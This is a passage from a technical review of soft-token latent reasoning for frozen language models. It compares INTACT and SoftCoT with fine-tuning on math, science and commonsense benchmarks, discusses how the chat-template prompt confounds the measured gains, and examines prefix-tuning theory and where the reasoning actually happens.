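For Llama-3.2-3B, Stage 1 took 6.2 hours on a single H100 graphics processor and Stage 2 another 10.3 hours.

### Accuracy, length and latency

The frozen models were three instruction-tuned Llama models and the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, which is not instruction-tuned. The table shows accuracy with at most 768 generated tokens. The INTACT figures are means and standard deviations over three encoders trained from different random seeds. "Other" is the average over SVAMP, GSM-Hard and MultiArith.

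| Frozen model | GSM8K, unaided | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Other, unaided | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.0 | 44.2 ± 1.0 | 48.7 ± 1.3 | 47.8 | 51.3 ± 1.0 | 54.5 ± 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.8 | 77.9 ± 0.3 | 79.3 ± 0.4 | 66.5 | 69.1 ± 0.3 | 68.8 ± 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.3 | 83.7 ± 0.6 | 83.6 ± 0.7 | 53.9 | 71.1 ± 1.1 | 72.1 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.6 | 78.0 ± 2.0 | 79.7 ± 0.5 | 74.6 | 75.0 ± 1.0 | 75.1 ± 0.5 |

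After Stage 2, all eight scores were higher than those of the unaided models. If we treat the GSM8K scores as independent samples, the gains are 2.4 standard errors for the 1B model, 2.2 for the 3B Llama, 7.1 for the 8B model and 1.3 for Qwen. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller, because the aided and unaided models answered the same problems. Fine-tuning the models on long worked solutions raised GSM8K accuracy even more.

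The outputs became shorter as well. Tire and colleagues counted tokens for only one of the three seeds:

| Frozen model | Tokens on GSM8K, unaided | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 252 | 241 | 215 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 261 | 225 | 195 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 754 | 269 | 182 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 273 | 246 | 145 |

INTACT trains soft tokens to replace written steps, but these counts show that the finished system replaces them only partly. Most problems in GSM8K-Aug have four steps or fewer, so four blocks would cover the whole solution. Yet after Stage 1 the 3B Llama model still wrote 225 tokens per problem, 86% as many as without soft tokens, so it evidently still wrote out most of its reasoning.

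Shorter outputs help most when the token limit is tight. With a 256-token limit, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K was 51.6% without soft tokens and 78.7% after Stage 2.

Tire and colleagues also measured the time per problem on the 3B Llama model, running one problem at a time. It fell 19%, from 4,180 to 3,386 milliseconds. Generating 65 fewer tokens at 16 milliseconds each saved about 1,047 milliseconds, but computing the soft tokens took 128 milliseconds, and slightly slower generation of the remaining tokens added another 125.

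### The chat template

Much of the gain on the 8B model comes from an unusually low unaided score. Meta trained the instruction-tuned Llama models on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, with special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Tire and colleagues gave the models only the question and a line break, without this template.

Under these conditions, the 8B model rarely stopped after solving a problem. It reached the 768-token limit on 97.1% of GSM8K problems, compared with 8.6% after Stage 1 and none after Stage 2. The extra text lowered scores because the scoring program uses the last number in the output when it finds no clearly marked answer. Cutting off the unaided model's output at 384 tokens raised its GSM8K score from 72.3% to 76.3%. On the other three sets, a limit of 256 tokens raised its average from 53.9% to 63.7%.

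Tire and colleagues also tested the unaided Llama models with the proper template. Each cell below gives GSM8K accuracy, with the number of generated tokens in parentheses. INTACT's accuracy is the mean over three seeds, and its token count comes from one seed.

| Frozen model | Unaided, question only | Unaided, chat template | INTACT, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.0 (252) | 47.3 (165) | 48.7 (215) |
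| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.8 (261) | 71.6 (172) | 79.3 (195) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.3 (754) | 78.4 (186) | 83.6 (182) |

The template raised the 8B model's GSM8K score to 78.4%, which reduces INTACT's gain from 11.3 points to 5.2. That is still 3.4 standard errors. On the other three sets, the gain shrinks from 18.2 points to 2.5. When each unaided model uses the better of the two prompts, INTACT's gains on GSM8K are 1.4 points at 1B, 3.5 at 3B and 5.2 at 8B.

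How much INTACT shortens the output depends even more on the prompt. With the template, the unaided 1B and 3B models wrote fewer tokens than INTACT, and the 8B model wrote only four more. At 16 milliseconds per token, the 3B model's 172 tokens would take about 2,760 milliseconds, less than INTACT's 3,386, although the template also made this model less accurate. The reduction on Qwen2.5-3B, from 273 to 145 tokens, doesn't have this particular problem because Qwen's base version has no instruction training that depends on a template.

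Even the chat template may not bring out the model's full ability. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared three prompt formats on mathematics tests. Instruction-tuned models did best when the template also contained an instruction written for mathematics problems, and they consistently lost accuracy without a template. Tire and colleagues tested the template without such an instruction. Xu and colleagues told the same 8B model to reason step by step and measured 79.6% without soft tokens. Meta reports 84.5% with eight worked examples in the prompt, according to NVIDIA's documentation of the Llama models.

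Meta's figure is slightly above INTACT's 83.6%, but the two tests also used different software, and nobody has tried INTACT with worked examples. Good prompting may therefore work about as well as the encoder on the 8B model. For the smaller models, Meta's scores with eight examples are 44.4% and 77.7%, both below INTACT's.

### Building the blocks jointly or independently

Tire and colleagues retrained the encoder in two simpler ways to test whether the blocks need to be built in sequence. In one version, a single encoder call produced all four blocks, so they could attend to one another but not to the frozen model's response to earlier blocks. In the other, the encoder computed each block from the question's hidden states alone. They trained each version once, with Stage 1 only, using the 8B model without its chat template.

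| Construction | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | Other three sets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 84.4 | 269 | 72.1 | 207 |
| Jointly | 82.0 | 522 | 70.1 | 598 |
| Independently | 82.4 | 767 | 69.9 | 761 |
| Unaided | 72.3 | 754 | 53.9 | 745 |

The accuracy differences between the three constructions on GSM8K are less than two standard errors, so they could be due to chance. The differences in output length are far too large to be chance. With independent blocks the model almost always ran to the token limit, and with joint blocks it did so on 52.5% of problems. Building the blocks in sequence mainly got the 8B model to stop, which the chat template also largely does. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether building in sequence improves the reasoning itself.

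The version with independent blocks produced as much text as the unaided model but scored ten points higher on GSM8K, so better accuracy did not require shorter output. The soft tokens may have improved the solutions, or they may have changed what the model wrote after each solution so that it no longer interfered with scoring. Accuracy fell when Tire and colleagues shuffled the blocks or took them from another question, which suggests that the soft tokens do more than signal a format.

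### A rerun of SoftCoT

SoftCoT is the earlier frozen-model system closest to INTACT. Tire and colleagues retrained SoftCoT on Llama-3.1-8B with Xu and colleagues' published script, then evaluated it and INTACT with SoftCoT's prompts and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The figures for this comparison come from one trained version of each system and are separate from INTACT's three-seed averages. Token counts include the soft tokens.

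| Test | SoftCoT accuracy | INTACT accuracy | SoftCoT tokens | INTACT tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 82.3 | 250 | 192 |
| SVAMP | 81.0 | 83.5 | 187 | 143 |
| GSM-Hard | 30.6 | 30.2 | 327 | 231 |
| MultiArith | 95.5 | 96.3 | 145 | 128 |

The retrained SoftCoT matches the 81.03% that Xu and colleagues reported for GSM8K, so the rerun appears to be fair. INTACT's 1.3-point lead on GSM8K is less than one standard error. Its reduction in tokens is clearer, at 23% on GSM8K and an average of 24% on the other three datasets.

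Xu and colleagues' unaided score of 79.6% is a rough baseline for the same conditions. Compared with that baseline, INTACT improves the 8B model's score by 2.7 points, about a quarter of its gain over the bare question.

The comparison does not show which part of INTACT's design accounts for its advantage, because the two systems differ in the source of the hidden states, the number of passes and the training objective. SoftCoT learns to make reference solutions more probable and has no equivalent of INTACT's second stage, which shortened the outputs of all four frozen models.

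### One encoder on twelve benchmarks

The encoders described so far learned only from school mathematics. Tire and colleagues trained another encoder for Llama-3.2-3B on 12,000 examples from Llama-Nemotron, a collection of worked solutions. About 64% of the examples were mathematics, 21% science and 14% code. They tested this one encoder on twelve benchmarks without further adjustment, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The results after Stage 2 come from one training run. The last two columns show the number of generated tokens plus INTACT's 16 soft tokens.

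| Benchmark | Unaided accuracy | INTACT accuracy | Unaided length | INTACT length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mathematics* | | | | |
| GSM8K | 75.4 | 78.7 | 358 | 255 |
| SVAMP | 77.9 | 81.6 | 289 | 198 |
| MultiArith | 95.5 | 97.5 | 215 | 155 |
| GSM-Hard | 26.2 | 26.6 | 448 | 352 |
| *Science* | | | | |
| OpenBookQA | 48.4 | 67.6 | 277 | 80 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50.1 | 72.6 | 234 | 82 |
| ARC-Easy | 67.5 | 86.2 | 262 | 98 |
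| SciQ | 77.3 | 87.3 | 338 | 123 |
| MMLU, science subjects | 43.8 | 54.3 | 376 | 148 |
| *Common sense* | | | | |
| ECQA | 52.6 | 64.2 | 214 | 61 |
| SocialIQA | 42.9 | 64.3 | 177 | 143 |
| HellaSwag | 32.4 | 56.2 | 776 | 60 |

Accuracy rose and length fell on all twelve tests. The accuracy gains were at most 3.7 points in mathematics, which made up most of the training data, and between 10 and 24 points everywhere else. The unaided model scored remarkably low on some of the other tests. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose which of four endings fits a passage, it scored 32.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

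Here, too, the prompt explains part of the gain, because these tests again omitted the chat template. Meta reports that the same 3B model scores 69.8% on HellaSwag and 78.6% on ARC-Challenge without worked examples, while INTACT reached 56.2% and 72.6%. Scoring methods may differ, but the model could clearly do much better on these two tests than it did in the unaided runs, and the encoder recovered only part of the difference.

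Tire and colleagues checked whether the scoring program had failed to find the unaided model's answers. It found one in at least 99.2% of outputs on every benchmark except ECQA, where the rate was 89.3%. Missing answers are therefore not the main cause of the unaided model's lower scores, but the prompt may still have led the model to choose worse answers. A constant set of soft tokens, trained in the same way, brought much smaller gains in science and common sense, so a general improvement in format cannot explain all of the encoder's gains.

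The training data contained no commonsense questions, and Tire and colleagues present the gains on the commonsense tests as transfer to a new domain. Some of what transferred may be the answer format. A quarter of the Stage 2 questions were about science and rewarded choosing the right letter, and the commonsense questions are also answered with a letter. Stage 2 contributed most of the gain on two of the three commonsense tests. On HellaSwag, it raised accuracy from 39.0% to 56.2% while cutting the average length from 756 positions to 60, including the 16 soft tokens. Most of the gain on HellaSwag therefore came as the frozen model's written reasoning nearly disappeared. Stage 2 limited solutions to 256 tokens, so a solution that had not reached an answer by then would usually have earned no reward.

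## Compared with fine-tuning the model itself

Developers ordinarily fine-tune a model to make it better at a task. The usual argument for using soft tokens instead has three premises, and the evidence, all from models of at most 9 billion parameters, supports only a weaker version of each. The first is that capable models lose skills when developers fine-tune them for latent reasoning. The second is that a frozen model cannot lose skills, because its weights never change. The third is that soft tokens recover most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

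### Do capable models forget?

Xu and colleagues froze the main model in SoftCoT to avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through further training. They did this because two fine-tuned versions of the same model had done worse than the original. One was trained on written solutions using LoRA at rank 16, and the other was Coconut, also trained using LoRA. The table gives accuracy in percent.

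| System | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | ASDiv-Aug | AQuA | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | ASDiv-Aug | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.61 | 86.78 | 54.65 | 83.70 | 87.19 | 64.53 |
| LoRA | 75.66 | 86.67 | 52.36 | 81.80 | 86.80 | 62.60 |
| Coconut | 76.12 | 86.80 | 53.15 | 82.49 | 86.90 | 63.39 |
| SoftCoT | 81.03 | 87.19 | 56.30 | 85.81 | 88.90 | 72.44 |

Xu and colleagues ran the fine-tuned baselines only once, while the other rows are means over five runs. Most of the losses are tiny, with no more than four problems lost on ASDiv-Aug and six on AQuA. The losses on GSM8K with Llama are larger, at 52 of 1,319 problems for LoRA and 46 for Coconut. Each is a little over two standard errors if we treat the scores as independent samples. On Qwen3-8B, Coconut lowered GSM8K accuracy from 91.86% to 87.95%, a drop of 3.3 standard errors.

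The drop on GSM8K is probably real, but it is weak evidence of forgetting, an explanation that Xu and colleagues call a conjecture. Forgetting would lower accuracy on tasks outside the new training data, whereas these models lost accuracy on the kind of problem they had just trained on. Latent reasoning doesn't explain the drop either, since ordinary LoRA training on written solutions left accuracy slightly lower than Coconut did in all six columns.

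A simpler explanation is that the models learned to imitate solutions that were worse than their own. We can test this using the fine-tuned baselines in *INTACT*. Tire and colleagues used LoRA at rank 128 to train on either terse or full solutions. The terse solutions came from GSM8K-Aug and had about 31 tokens of calculation each, while the full worked solutions came from the Llama-Nemotron mixture and had about 750 tokens each. The table shows GSM8K accuracy.

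| Model | Unaided | Fine-tuned on terse text | Fine-tuned on full text | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.0 | 61.6 | 53.1 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.8 | 71.5 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.3 | 74.2 | 87.3 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.6 | 74.8 | 81.8 | 79.7 |

Fine-tuning on terse text greatly improved the weakest model but hurt the two 3B models. It also left the 8B model below the 78.4% it reaches unaided with its chat template. Fine-tuning on full solutions improved all four models. Both kinds of fine-tuning used the same LoRA setup, so changing the weights cannot by itself explain the losses. A model that already writes good solutions has little to learn from a list of calculations, and training on one teaches it to write less.

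The comparison has some limitations. Tire and colleagues took the terse results at 1B and 3B from another paper, whose test conditions may differ. The mathematics solutions in the full text came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the small models were learning from a much stronger one. They didn't need much training, though. Tire and colleagues used the version saved after 200 steps, or about 3,200 examples at the script's batch size of 16.

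Their twelve-benchmark experiment comes closer to a test of forgetting. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the full text, which contains no commonsense questions, and the fine-tuned model scored higher than the unaided model on all twelve tests, including the three commonsense tests. Their scores for the unaided model on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge were far below those Meta reports, so the comparison could hide some forgetting. But the results show no sign of the broad loss of ability that is supposed to justify freezing the model.

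### How much of the benefit do soft tokens recover?

On GSM8K with the three larger models, INTACT scores 4.9 to 9.4 points higher than fine-tuning on terse text, but 2.1 to 3.7 points lower than fine-tuning on full solutions. Fine-tuning on full solutions also leads by 1.3 to 1.7 points on the other three mathematics tests. On the 1B model, both kinds of fine-tuning beat INTACT.

On GSM8K, INTACT recovers about half of the gain from fine-tuning on full solutions for the 1B and 3B models. For the 8B model, it recovers three quarters of the gain measured from the bare question, or 58% measured from the chat template. "Most of the benefit" is therefore a generous description. Keeping the main model frozen does worse still when that model is very small. When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained the main model alongside its coprocessor, at 0.1 and 0.6 billion parameters, it scored at least 15 points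 higher than the frozen version.

In these figures, fine-tuning used better training text than INTACT, whose mathematics encoders were trained only on GSM8K-Aug. In the twelve-benchmark experiment, both systems were trained on the Llama-Nemotron mixture. The table shows average accuracy in each domain for Llama-3.2-3B, with one trained version of each system.

| Domain | Unaided | INTACT, Stage 1 | INTACT, Stage 2 | Fine-tuned |
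|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 68.8 | 70.4 | 71.1 | 73.6 |
| Science | 57.4 | 69.1 | 73.6 | 74.6 |
| Common sense | 42.6 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning leads INTACT by 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.0 in science, but trails it by 6.2 in common sense. Nearly all of the commonsense gap comes from SocialIQA, a test about social situations, where INTACT scored 64.3% and the fine-tuned model 46.7%. On the other two commonsense tests, INTACT averaged 60.2% and the fine-tuned model 59.8%.

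INTACT also had a second stage of training that the fine-tuned model did not. After Stage 1, which uses worked solutions as fine-tuning does, INTACT trails the fine-tuned model in all three domains. It takes the lead in common sense only after the second stage, reinforcement learning on correct answers. Developers could also apply this reinforcement learning to LoRA matrices, and until someone does, we can't attribute the commonsense lead to keeping the model frozen.

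### Latent methods that change the weights

INTACT's results look much stronger against other latent-reasoning methods. Tire and colleagues compared it with three methods that fine-tune the main model on GSM8K-Aug. CODI trains a model's latent reasoning to match its own written reasoning, LOTUS refines a block of latent vectors by passing it through the model repeatedly, and MUX makes each latent vector stand for a stretch of the written solution. The table shows the method that did best of these three on GSM8K for each model.

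| Model | Best latent method | Unaided | INTACT | INTACT's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.3 (LOTUS) | 44.0 | 48.7 | −8.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.0 (LOTUS) | 75.8 | 79.3 | +9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.4 (MUX) | 72.3 | 83.6 | +18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.7 (LOTUS) | 77.6 | 79.7 | +13.0 |

The margin grows with the size of the Llama model, and the strength of the frozen model probably explains most of this trend (second and third columns). From 3B upward, the unaided model already beats every latent method in the comparison. With its chat template, the unaided 8B model leads MUX by 13.0 points, so the encoder adds only the remaining 5.2 points of the margin. At 1B, the unaided model is weak and retraining can improve it much more.

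The 8B result also comes from a comparison with only one competitor, MUX. Tire and colleagues had no comparable trained version of CODI or LOTUS at that size. They trained MUX themselves, using a lower learning rate because training collapsed at the published one. MUX did no better on GSM8K at 8B than at 3B, which may be due to the method or the tuning. On MultiArith, where the problems are easy, it solved 100%, slightly more than INTACT.

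Other work also finds that latent methods often fall short of ordinary fine-tuning. In *Soft Teacher Forcing*, Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on GSM8K's written solutions and reached 44.7% accuracy. They then continued training from those weights with Coconut's schedule, replacing a third of the written solution at each stage. Accuracy fell to 26.0%, then 19.4%, then 13.6%, about what the model scored when trained to answer without reasoning.

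The trouble seems to lie in how Coconut builds its vectors, and it has a remedy that still changes the weights. Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, found that Coconut's average over four mathematics tests fell from 50.3% on a 3B Llama model to 41.5% on the 8B one. The larger model uses separate matrices for input and output embeddings, which makes its hidden states especially poor inputs. After only two latent steps, the vectors for different questions had become nearly identical. Liu, Min and Cheng therefore blended each hidden state h with the kind of mixture of word embeddings that Soft Thinking uses:

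z = α h + (1 − α) Σ p(w) e(w)

Their method also lets the model switch between text and latent steps, inserting latent ones where it is unsure of the next word. With an 8B model, it averaged 68.8%, compared with 61.7% for fine-tuning on written reasoning alone. Without the blend, it scored 45.3%. Latent reasoning can therefore improve an 8B model when its weights are trained. However, their starting model was weak. After fine-tuning on written solutions, it solved only 49.5% of GSM8K, while the instruction-tuned version solves roughly 80% unaided. The experiment is therefore little evidence of whether the method preserves skills that a model already has.

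Soft tokens can also be used to fine-tune the model itself. Fahes and colleagues took the embedding of each correct word in the training solutions and mixed it, in random proportions, with an average of the embeddings the model predicted at that position. After training, the model reasons in ordinary text. The method raised GSM8K accuracy on Gemma-2 2B from 44.7% to 49.3%, and by 2.1 to 4.1 points on each of seven models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Training took 42% longer. The fine-tuning that frozen-model systems are compared with is therefore improving too.

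### Unchanged weights and changed behavior

Freezing guarantees that the model computes exactly what it did before if the program leaves out the soft tokens. This guarantee does not hold while the auxiliary module is on, because soft tokens can change every word the model generates after them.

Soft tokens can make a frozen model much less accurate, even though its weights don't change. Without its preservation term, INTACT nearly halved Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K. Even with a properly trained encoder, giving the 8B model soft tokens computed for a different question lowered its accuracy from 84.4% to 70.9%, slightly below the 72.3% it scored without soft tokens.

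SoftCoT lowered the average scores of the larger models in one independent test. Liu, Min and Cheng trained it on top of the same fine-tuned models as their other baselines. The average rose from 29.9% to 33.2% at 1B, but fell from 50.5% to 43.7% at 3B and from 61.7% to 46.1% at 8B. These results conflict with the gains Xu and colleagues found on instruction-tuned models. They warrant some caution, because the text and table in Liu, Min and Cheng's paper disagree about the scores of another baseline that uses an assistant. Still, the 15.6-point drop at 8B is far larger than any drop Xu and colleagues attributed to forgetting.

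A frozen model can therefore fail to use a skill that its weights still contain. An operator can get the skill back by switching the module off, but has to notice the failure first. Tests of SoftCoT and INTACT have used questions with short, checkable answers, so they don't measure how soft tokens affect other behavior, such as long-form writing or the refusal of harmful requests.

### What a prefix can and cannot change

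*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) gives a mathematical argument which suggests that soft tokens should be weaker than fine-tuning. It analyzes prefix-tuning, which puts learned constant vectors in front of the input to every attention layer. Prompt tuning, which learns vectors only for the model's input, is a weaker special case. In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), restricting the learned vectors to the embedding layer lowered performance significantly.

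Consider one attention head at one position. Let w_j be the share of attention that goes to word j, and y = Σ w_j v_j the head's output. Now add a prefix vector with value v_s that takes a share a of the attention. The other shares must shrink to make room, and they all shrink by the same factor:

w_j′ = (1 − a) w_j

y′ = a v_s + (1 − a) y

Suppose the head gives one word 0.6 of its attention and another 0.2. If the prefix takes half of the attention, the words get 0.3 and 0.1, and the ratio is still three to one. No prefix can make this head attend more to the second word than to the first. A prefix can only pull the output toward v_s, which is the same for every question. Fine-tuning changes the matrices that produce queries and keys, so it can reverse the ratio.

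Petrov and colleagues showed the difference using a one-layer transformer trained to sort digits in ascending order. After full fine-tuning, it sorted 85% of test sequences in descending order, but with a learned prefix it sorted none in that order. Prefixes worked well when the model already had the skill. A model trained on four tasks at once, with no indication of which one to perform, did each about a quarter of the time, and a prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to 90% or more. A prefix could also combine two known skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. Accuracy was only 1% on a task that required counting repeated digits, which was new to the model.

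The equations are exact for a single layer. In a deeper network, a prefix alters the vectors that later layers receive, which can shift those layers' attention. Petrov and colleagues argue that the effect is still more limited than that of fine-tuning.

Several later results seem to contradict these limits, but they prove only that a suitable model and prefix exist. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov and coauthors proved that a single attention head can approximate any continuous function given the right prefix. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) cites a further proof that prompts can make a transformer emulate other neural networks. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) points out that the 2024 paper includes no training experiments and does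 not show that training would find the prefix. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) objects that such constructions do not capture the behavior of real pretrained models.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves both that a specially built transformer can approximate any function of a broad class through its prompt, and that for a given one-layer transformer there are datasets no prompt can make it reproduce. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found a limit experimentally, in a network trained to predict flips of coins with random biases. Soft prefixes improved the network's predictions when every coin was one of two known types, but could not make them optimal. After any sequence of flips, an ideal predictor with this training would assign the coin's bias a probability distribution with a single peak,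 while the new task requires one with two peaks.

The 2023 argument largely does not apply to SoftCoT and INTACT, for two reasons. First, both systems place their soft tokens after the input and add them only at the embedding layer, a case that Petrov and colleagues note their result does not cover. Such a token attends to the question in every layer, so from the second layer on its value v_s depends on the question, even if its starting vector is constant. Second, an auxiliary module computes the starting vector from the question, so v_s already varies in the first layer. The equation for y′ still holds for each question separately, but the direction of the pull can now differ between questions.

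In the sorting example, an auxiliary module that had learned to sort in descending order could put the sorted list into the soft tokens, and the frozen model would only have to write it out. It is uncertain how much information a real model can extract from one vector. Petrov and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens as the prompt for LLaMA-7B and got 24,426 different continuations. They found 46,812 by varying a single soft token instead, without searching exhaustively.

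The theory therefore limits what the frozen model can learn, but not what the whole system can learn. INTACT's six-layer encoder could in principle learn a new procedure. SoftCoT has much less room to do so, because both of its language models are frozen and only a linear map is trained. In both systems, the soft tokens come after the question, so they cannot change how the frozen model processes the question itself, whereas fine-tuning can.

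### Costs and reversibility

Training a small module takes far less memory than training all of a model's weights, but so does LoRA. The table compares the options for Llama-3.2-3B. The memory figures are estimates for the two running averages that AdamW, a standard training algorithm, keeps for each trained parameter, at four bytes per average.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 128 | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|
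| Trained parameters | 3.2 billion | 194.5 million | 107 million |
| Memory for running averages | 26 GB | 1.6 GB | 0.9 GB |
| Extra work per question | none | none once merged | four encoder calls, 16 positions |
| Way back to the original model | reload the old weights | remove the added matrices | leave out the soft tokens |

INTACT trains about half as many parameters as this version of LoRA. But LoRA's parameter count is proportional to its rank, so rank 16 would need only 24 million parameters, less than a quarter as many as the encoder. SoftCoT's projection is even smaller, with 8.4 million parameters for the 8B model, but SoftCoT also has to keep a 1B assistant in memory, which takes more than 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

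All of these methods have to run the main model during training. Gradients pass through the frozen model, so the program has to store its intermediate results, as it does for LoRA. INTACT's second stage also takes a lot of compute because it generates 76,800 solutions (800 steps, 12 questions per step and eight solutions per question). The fine-tuned baseline needed about 3,200 ready-made examples and no generation.

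At inference, a merged LoRA model runs as fast per token as the original, so INTACT has to make up for the time its encoder takes by shortening the output. In the twelve-benchmark experiment, it did so in science and common sense. Counting its 16 soft tokens, it used 106 positions per science question, compared with 171 for the fine-tuned model, and 88 per common-sense question, compared with 136. In mathematics it used slightly more, 240 compared with 232. Reinforcement learning produced most of the shortening in those two domains, and it might shorten a fine-tuned model's output as well.

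Soft tokens are convenient to remove, but anyone who keeps a copy of the original weights can also undo fine-tuning. With soft tokens, a single loaded model can answer one request with the module and the next without it. Unmerged LoRA matrices also allow this, though they add a little computation for every token. Neither an INTACT encoder nor a set of LoRA matrices carries over to a new model.

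## Where the reasoning is carried out

A higher score does not show which network did the reasoning. Asking where the reasoning happens can mean four things: which network computes the intermediate steps, where information about the solution first appears, what the answer depends on, and which network's weights encode the skill.

The problem about John's running, where 60 miles in 6 hours gives 10 miles per hour, shows how these can differ. Suppose a researcher could read the number 6 from a soft token. Information about the solution would then exist before the frozen model had written a word. But in INTACT, the frozen model's own layers might have computed the 6, and the encoder might only have passed it on. The answer also might not depend on the soft token, since the frozen model can add up the hours again as it writes. To test whether it does, the researcher would have to change the soft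 token so that it represented 8 hours and see whether the answer became 7.5. Even if it did, the ability to divide 60 by 8 would be in the frozen model's weights.

Models sometimes hold information they do not use. Wu and colleagues gave a model a soft token that was a 60/40 blend of two words. Likely continuations of both words became readable from the hidden state in the first two or three layers, but later layers increasingly favored the stronger word. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports a similar gap for GPT-2 models trained on GSM8K. It compares CODI with a control whose latent positions held only learned constants. Intermediate results were readable more often in the control than in CODI, yet the control solved 26.4% of the problems, compared with 41.8% for CODI.

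Testing whether a model's output depends on a latent step requires an intervention. The experimenter replaces the latent step h_t with another value h̃_t, lets the model continue, and compares the new output with the original. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes this replacement as do(h_t ← h̃_t).

### Four explanations of the gains

The auxiliary module may solve part of the problem and pass on an intermediate result. It may instead supply a hint, such as which facts or operations matter, and leave every step to the frozen model. Alternatively, soft tokens may help regardless of their content, by giving the frozen model more positions to compute in. Finally, training may have turned them into a general instruction on how to lay out a solution, how to state the answer and when to stop.

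These explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes the soft tokens:

| Explanation | Blank or random vectors | Soft tokens from another question | One trained constant for all questions | More capable module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial solution | gain disappears | wrong answers | little gain | larger gain |
| Hint | gain disappears | some harm | little gain | somewhat larger gain |
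| Extra positions | gain remains | gain remains | gain remains | no difference |
| Format | gain mostly disappears | gain remains | gain remains | no difference |

If the soft tokens contain a partial solution, the frozen model should also have fewer steps left to write. More than one explanation can be true of the same system.

### SoftCoT with blank tokens, text hints and larger assistants

Xu and colleagues compared soft tokens with two simpler additions to the prompt. One was a row of blank tokens, copies of the placeholder that carries no information. The other was the 24-token text hint from the same assistant. The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets.

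| Added to the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.21 | 70.29 |
| Blank tokens | 68.49 | 70.60 |
| Text hint | 69.67 | 71.64 |
| SoftCoT's soft tokens | 70.52 | 75.06 |

Adding blank tokens improved each model by only 0.3 points, even with the best of the four counts Xu and colleagues tried (4, 8, 16 and 24). Extra positions alone therefore account for about an eighth of SoftCoT's gain on Llama and a smaller share on Qwen. This estimate may understate the value of extra positions, because models need training to use blank ones well, as Goyal and colleagues found with pause tokens.

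The text hint achieved 63% of SoftCoT's gain on Llama and 28% on Qwen. Its prompt also contained the passage about a weaker assistant's suggestions, which may have had its own effect. The remaining difference between the text hint and SoftCoT may reflect an advantage of vectors over words, but it may also reflect training, since SoftCoT is the only one of these conditions that learned from training examples. Results on the individual datasets suggest that training matters. The next table shows SoftCoT's lead over the text hint in percentage points.

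| Dataset | Form of the answer | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | number | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| ASDiv-Aug | number | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| AQuA | option | 0.5 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| StrategyQA | yes or no | 2.5 | 7.9 | 0.4 |
| Date Understanding | option | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

On the two datasets with numerical answers, soft tokens never beat the text hint by more than a point. Every larger lead is on a dataset where the model chooses from a short list. That pattern fits the format explanation, because training can teach a model to commit to one of the listed answers. It would also fit if the soft tokens carried a hint about which option is right, since a vector might convey that better than a few words. The large lead on Date Understanding with Qwen3-8B came from a projection trained on other datasets, so what the projection learned was not specific to that test.

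The size of the assistant made almost no difference. With Qwen2.5-7B as the frozen model, assistants of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gave 85.76%, 85.81% and 85.84% on GSM8K, a range of about one problem in 1,319. But models of these sizes differ widely in ability. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) measured 25%, 52% and 72% on the same test for the three models' base versions, which lack instruction training.

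If the assistant solved part of the problem, the largest one should have helped most. However, an assistant makes only one pass, and even a large model cannot work out much in that. Tire and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to answer GSM8K problems without writing any steps, and it solved 26.5% of them, presumably easier ones that the frozen model would solve anyway. The flat scores thus make a partial solution unlikely, but the assistant could still be giving a simple hint that a 0.5-billion-parameter model can give as well as a 7-billion-parameter one.

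### Random vectors in place of trained ones

*From Noise to Diversity* (2026) replaces SoftCoT's trained soft tokens with random vectors. Each entry comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the model's word embeddings. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the frozen model, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, was 72.87% with the trained soft tokens and 73.67% with random ones. Shuffling the numbers within each trained vector gave 74.80%. The vectors did affect the model, because training SoftCoT with a learning rate a thousand times too high lowered accuracy to 30.60%.

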